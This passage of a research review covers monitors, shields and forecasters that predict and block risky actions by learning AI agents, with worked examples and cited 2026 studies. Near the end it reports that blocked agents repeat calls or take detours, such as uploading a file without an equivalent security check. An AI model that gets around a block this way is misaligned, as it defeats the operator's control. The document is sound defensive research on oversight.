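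Their theorem requires an accurate world model. If the shield is to estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted next-state distributions must be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. For ten steps and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.0000125, which keeps the total variation distance at each step to at most 0.25 percentage points. The shield then needs about 2,950 rollouts for 95% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the accuracy condition is strong and may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space.

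The condition is even harder to meet for an in-context learner. The robot's policy changes during training, but the shield can treat it as fixed within each rollout. An in-context learner's policy changes during the rollout, so the "state" in the theorem would have to include the agent's entire history. The world model would then have to be accurate for histories that no agent has yet produced.

Another approach is to measure the world model's errors and leave a margin for them. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) scaled prediction errors to make them comparable across different distances into the future, then recorded the largest error in each held-out driving run. They used a high quantile of these errors to draw a tube around each predicted path, and accepted a manoeuvre only if the whole tube was safe. In simulated parking with a tractor and trailer, the share of runs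 with a violation fell from 34.4% to 0%. The published percentages imply 96 runs per task, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The tube is reliable only if new runs resemble the held-out ones, and a learner that tries something unfamiliar would undermine that condition. The shield also checks sequences of actions that a planner has already written down, so it never has to predict how the agent will react to a result. Such a learner has no plan written in advance for the shield to check.

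*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict whether a language-model agent's later actions would be risky. They predicted up to six actions ahead in office workflows and up to three in household tasks. In one mode, the predictor judged the later action directly, and in the other, it first wrote out the steps in between. The second mode is close to simulation, except that the predictor guessed the agent's actions instead of querying the agent.

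Several models detected far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy could still stay fairly stable because most actions are harmless. Writing out the intermediate steps didn't reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B predicted six actions ahead with the full safety rules in the prompt, writing out the steps made it more accurate overall but worse at detecting risks. Using forecasts to check and revise actions before they run also takes a lot of computation. In the office workflows, it raised average token use from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task.

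*SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts violations without simulating the agent. It reduces the history to a risk level based on what data the agent has accessed, how powerful its tools are and whether its actions can be undone. A Markov chain, which assigns fixed probabilities to moves between these levels, then gives the chance of an eventual violation. The method detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms in 11.8% of safe cases. Because the probabilities are calculated beforehand, prediction takes almost no computation, but it can't account for an agent that has learned during the task to move between the levels differently unless the operator re-estimates the probabilities.

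## Using a prediction to stop or change an action

A forecast helps a monitor only if acting on it works better than waiting for the agent to propose an action and then checking it. A shield checks the proposed action without having to predict it. The case for prediction therefore depends on the situations that a shield handles badly.

### Checking the action itself

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

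Designers build either kind of shield before the agent runs, from a safety rule and a coarse model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds every state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of those states. For example, a tank holds up to 100 litres, and its inflow valve has to stay open for three seconds once opened, letting in up to 2 litres per second. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can close, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

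Shielding is a strong argument against needing predictions at all, because the shield checks the real action instead of a forecast that could be wrong. If the environment model is right, the guarantee holds for any policy, including one whose behaviour changes as its history grows. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a post-posed shield also works on an agent with a fixed policy that takes no account of the shield, so it could be added to an in-context learner without retraining.

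A good shield also interferes very little. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls a shield minimally interfering if it blocks an action only when executing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. If arm B in the running example is unsafe, a post-posed shield blocks only the 30.4% of a Thompson sampler's choices that are B, whereas a monitor that intervened before the choice would also interrupt some harmless pulls of A.

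Some shields work on the action distribution instead of a single action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) defines a shield as a function that maps the history and the agent's action probabilities to new probabilities. A simple version keeps only the safe actions. If only A is safe, this would raise the Thompson sampler's probability of choosing A from 69.6% to 100% before the random draw. Such a shield needs no separate forecaster if the agent chooses in a single forward pass.

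### When an early warning adds something

The guarantee depends on the environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge. A shield with an adequate model brakes in time without predicting what the driver will do, but one that checks only whether the current action breaks a rule may not step in until no safe action is left.

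Guardrails for language-model agents often check one action at a time. Those in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) apply simple rules to each proposed tool call and pass it, block it or return advice. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) is a language model that judges each action against the user's instruction and the current screen. Neither description includes a model of where a series of approved actions could lead.

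Suppose an agent is upgrading a server. It shuts down the old software, which the rules allow, and then proposes installing a package that the rules forbid. Blocking the installation leaves the service offline. A monitor that had predicted the installation before the shutdown could have stopped the agent while the old software was still running.

Stopping a harmful sequence of actions doesn't always require prediction. In the earlier example of a data leak, a shield that has recorded the agent reading the customer database can block the email. Prediction is useful when stopping a sequence at its last step would be too late or too expensive, as with the server.

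Forecasts can also give a slow review a head start. This isn't necessary if the agent can safely wait, because the monitor can hold the action until the review is finished. In *GuardianAgentBench*, a guardrail blocks the call permanently once the agent has used up its retries, and sends the full history to a person. But suppose that waiting causes problems, an automated review takes 10 seconds, and a forecast arrives 8 seconds before the action. If the forecast is right 60% of the time, starting the review early cuts the average wait from 10 seconds to 5.2. With a five-minute human review, the same forecast would cut the average wait by less than 5 seconds. A wrong forecast wastes some computation but does no harm, as long as the monitor still checks the real action.

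### How likely harm must be before a monitor intervenes

A monitor that can't wait for the real action has to decide from a probability. Let p be the probability that the agent's next action will cause harm if nobody intervenes, c the cost of a needless intervention, and m the cost of a missed harm. If a justified intervention costs nothing and always works, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and doing nothing has an expected cost of pm. The monitor should intervene when

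(1 − p)c < pm, or equivalently p > c / (c + m).

In the running example, suppose every pull of B is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a needless intervention, which has a loss of c. The threshold is then 1/11, or 9.1%. B has a probability of 30.4%, so the monitor should intervene even though A is the more likely action. The expected loss is 0.70c if it intervenes and 3.04c if it does nothing. Intervening is better whenever a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless intervention.

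The rule uses the probability of harm, which can be lower than the probability of the action. If a third of the pulls of B caused harm, p would be 10.1%, still just above the threshold. If the intervention prevents the harm only with probability s, the threshold rises to c/(c + sm), which is 16.7% here for s = 0.5.

Top-1 accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecaster is good enough. A forecaster that gave B a probability of only 5% would have the best possible top-1 accuracy here, but that probability is below the threshold, so the operator's losses would be more than four times those with a calibrated forecaster.

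Calibration matters most near the intervention threshold, however, and some large forecasting errors do not change the decision. A Thompson sampler's probability of picking B ranges from 9.7% to 58.6% across the three priors discussed earlier. An observer who assumes the wrong prior may predict the wrong arm, but the monitor intervenes in each case because all three probabilities are above the 9.1% threshold.

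Calibration isn't enough, though. Suppose the agent picks B 2% of the time at half of its steps and 58.8% of the time at the others. A forecaster that always predicts 30.4% is calibrated, but it leads the monitor to intervene at every step, for an average loss of 0.70c. If the forecaster can distinguish the two kinds of step, the monitor can intervene only at the risky ones, which reduces the average loss to 0.31c.

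### Why most alarms can be false

Unsafe actions are usually much rarer than in the two-arm example. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, and a forecaster detects 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are unsafe and 90 of those trigger an alarm. The 9,900 safe actions trigger another 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

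Even catching every unsafe action would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. If one case in a hundred were a violation, only about 7.5% of the alarms from *SafetyDrift*, which has a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, would be correct.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on the response to an alarm. By the rule above, acting on the alarm is worthwhile if a miss does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless intervention. This condition is easy to meet if the response is a second automated check, but harder if the response ends the task. False alarms also become more likely over long tasks. At a rate of 5% per step, and with independent errors, a harmless task of 14 steps has a 51% chance of at least one. An operator could therefore use the forecast to choose which actions to review more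 carefully, then decide whether to block them based on that review.

### Training the agent to explore within a budget

Developers can also train the agent itself to limit harm while it explores. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, called SCARED. After each action, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward. The expected total cost of each episode should stay within a budget δ that the user sets. The agent has to learn from its history which actions have high costs.

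During training, the agent maximises

E[ Σ_k G(τ_k) ] − λ Σ_k max( 0, E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ ),

where G(τ_k) is the total reward of episode k and G_c(τ_k) its total cost. The penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the budget. Its weight λ rises while the worst episode is over budget and falls when every episode is under. The agent also receives the remaining budget as an input, which starts at δ and shrinks with each cost. Under some regularity assumptions, Moeini and colleagues prove that any stable point of this procedure is an optimal policy within the budget, but they don't prove that training reaches one.

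The simplest test is a 9 × 9 grid with a goal and obstacles (25, for example) that the agent cannot see. The agent receives a reward for reaching the goal and a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. In training, the goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, but in testing they were mostly near the edges. The researchers used a similar layout for simulated robots and tested two walking robots on unfamiliar target speeds.

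In all these environments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as the history grew. A version of Algorithm Distillation trained on the learning histories of a safety-constrained algorithm did nearly as well in the grid, but its costs didn't fall in the robot navigation tasks and rose for one of the walking robots. Two methods that update their weights during testing also didn't reduce costs reliably. SCARED collected more reward when given a larger budget, and nearly all its episodes stayed within it.

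A budget suits harms that are tolerable in small numbers. The grid agent finds obstacles by stepping on them, and its test budgets allowed 1 to 10 units of cost per episode, so this kind of learning is unsuitable for an action that must never happen. The formal constraint also limits only the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and 50 units in the tenth would satisfy a budget of 5. Moeini and colleagues recommend combining the method with human oversight and other safety mechanisms, and note that it requires a cost signal for the harm.

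After this kind of training, a forecaster still has to predict what the agent will do, and must also track the agent's remaining budget. Two SCARED agents with the same history can act differently if their budgets differ, and one agent may become more cautious as its budget runs down. A copy used for prediction would have to receive the same remaining budget as the agent.

### Tightening limits when change is too fast

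A monitor can also respond to a forecast by tightening the safety limits, without stopping any particular action. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does this for a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic conditions change. One network summarises recent driving as a list of numbers, and a second predicts that list ten updates ahead. The distance A between the current and predicted lists measures how much the agent will have to adapt.

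The system compares A with a capacity C, estimated from the size of earlier changes after which the agent returned to safe driving in time. An action is allowed if its predicted risk is below a limit

τ = τ₀ − λ · max( 0, A/C − 1 ),

where τ₀ is the normal limit and λ here sets how sharply it tightens. With τ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, a predicted change 50% larger than the capacity lowers the limit to 0.4. If the agent's chosen action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with the allowed action that has the lowest risk.

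The table gives the share of time steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten training runs. The reward penalty discourages risky actions when the predicted change exceeds the capacity.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
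| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

No version had a shield with a constant limit, so the shield might have reduced violations just as much without the forecast. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after a change include about 500 more changes and aren't a separate period of adaptation.

A related experiment on the same driving task does include a constant limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, reports an average of 165.1 violations without constraints, 4.8 with fixed constraints and 1.6 with adaptive ones. Fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations, and adapting them removed about two thirds of the rest but lowered reward by 8%. The adaptive version combined the adaptation-speed rule with two other mechanisms and read the current traffic conditions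 directly from the simulator, which a real car couldn't do.

Both systems predict changes in the environment, not the agent's next action, and both agents learn by updating their weights. A similar monitor for an in-context learner might tighten its limits when it predicts that the agent's behaviour will change faster than the forecaster can be checked against new choices, but neither experiment tests this.

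### How an intervention changes the next prediction

A monitor's intervention can become part of the history that determines the agent's later actions, and its effect depends on what that history records. Suppose a shield in the running example blocks the Thompson sampler's choice of B and pulls A instead, and A succeeds. If the history records only A's success, the agent has a 27.2% chance of picking B next.

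Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two other options for agents that learn by updating their weights. The designer can punish the blocked action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the example, adding a failure for B as punishment lowers B's probability to 13.7%, while crediting B with A's success raises it to 40.7%. A forecaster that assumes the wrong option could be off by 27 percentage points after one blocked action.

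Blocking an action can also keep an agent proposing it when it would otherwise do so less and less. Suppose the shield replaces every pull of B with a pull of A, and the history records only A's results. The agent gets no new data on B, so its uncertainty about B never shrinks. If A keeps succeeding two thirds of the time, the chance of proposing B settles at about 26%. In the uninterrupted run with ten times as much data on both arms, it was 7.4%. A forecaster trained on uninterrupted runs, where exploration fades, would increasingly underestimate how often the agent proposes B.

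If a block isn't recorded in the history, a deterministic agent can get stuck proposing the same action. UCB1's scores stay the same, so it proposes B again every time. *OSGuard* allows at most three proposals from the same state. If blocks were not recorded, UCB1 would use all three on B, while a Thompson sampler would do so only 2.8% of the time.

Language-model agents show similar repetition. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a set of formally verified guardrails for tool calls, Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when the guardrail gave no explanation, so 48% of its blocked calls were repeats. With explanations, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions, and the share of repeats fell to 28%. Across all five models, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that an agent later completed by meeting the missing requirement rose from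 5.5% to 9.1%. A forecaster fitted to runs without explanations would probably predict too many repeats in runs with them.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes a guardrail whose language-model judge receives a record of the calls that ran but not the ones it blocked. Agents often repeat a blocked call and receive the same explanation again. A forecaster given only executed calls would also miss the blocked attempts. *MENTOR*'s own shield suggests an exact call that the rules would allow, either a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the blocked call. This may make the agent's next action easier to predict, since the forecaster would have the suggestion as input.

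A blocked agent may look for another route. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies what agents do when a tool fails, which to the agent is similar to being blocked. They may retry, switch tools or make a new plan. For example, if a file scanner is unavailable, an agent may use another scanner or upload the file without an equivalent check. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that a block can redirect an agent's task instead of ending it.

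These studies measure how agents respond to blocks and failures, but no published work appears to measure how much a forecaster's accuracy falls once a monitor starts intervening. Accuracy should fall most for surrogates, probes and fitted strategy rules, because their training data may contain no blocked actions. A copy of the agent avoids this problem if it receives the same record of the block.

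Researchers could measure the loss by adapting the design of *ReplayLens* (2026), which changes only the recorded outcomes in an agent's history, keeps the agent and the next task the same, and compares the resulting choices. To test interventions, they could prepare two histories that differ only in whether the last action ran or was blocked, then score the forecaster on the agent's next action in each.

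Intervening early also prevents the operator from checking the forecast, because the monitor redirects the agent before it proposes an action. The operator could let the agent continue after a random share of alarms, but only when a shield can still block the action safely. The agent's proposal would show whether the forecast was right, and the operator could use those cases to recalibrate the forecaster for the conditions in which it now works.
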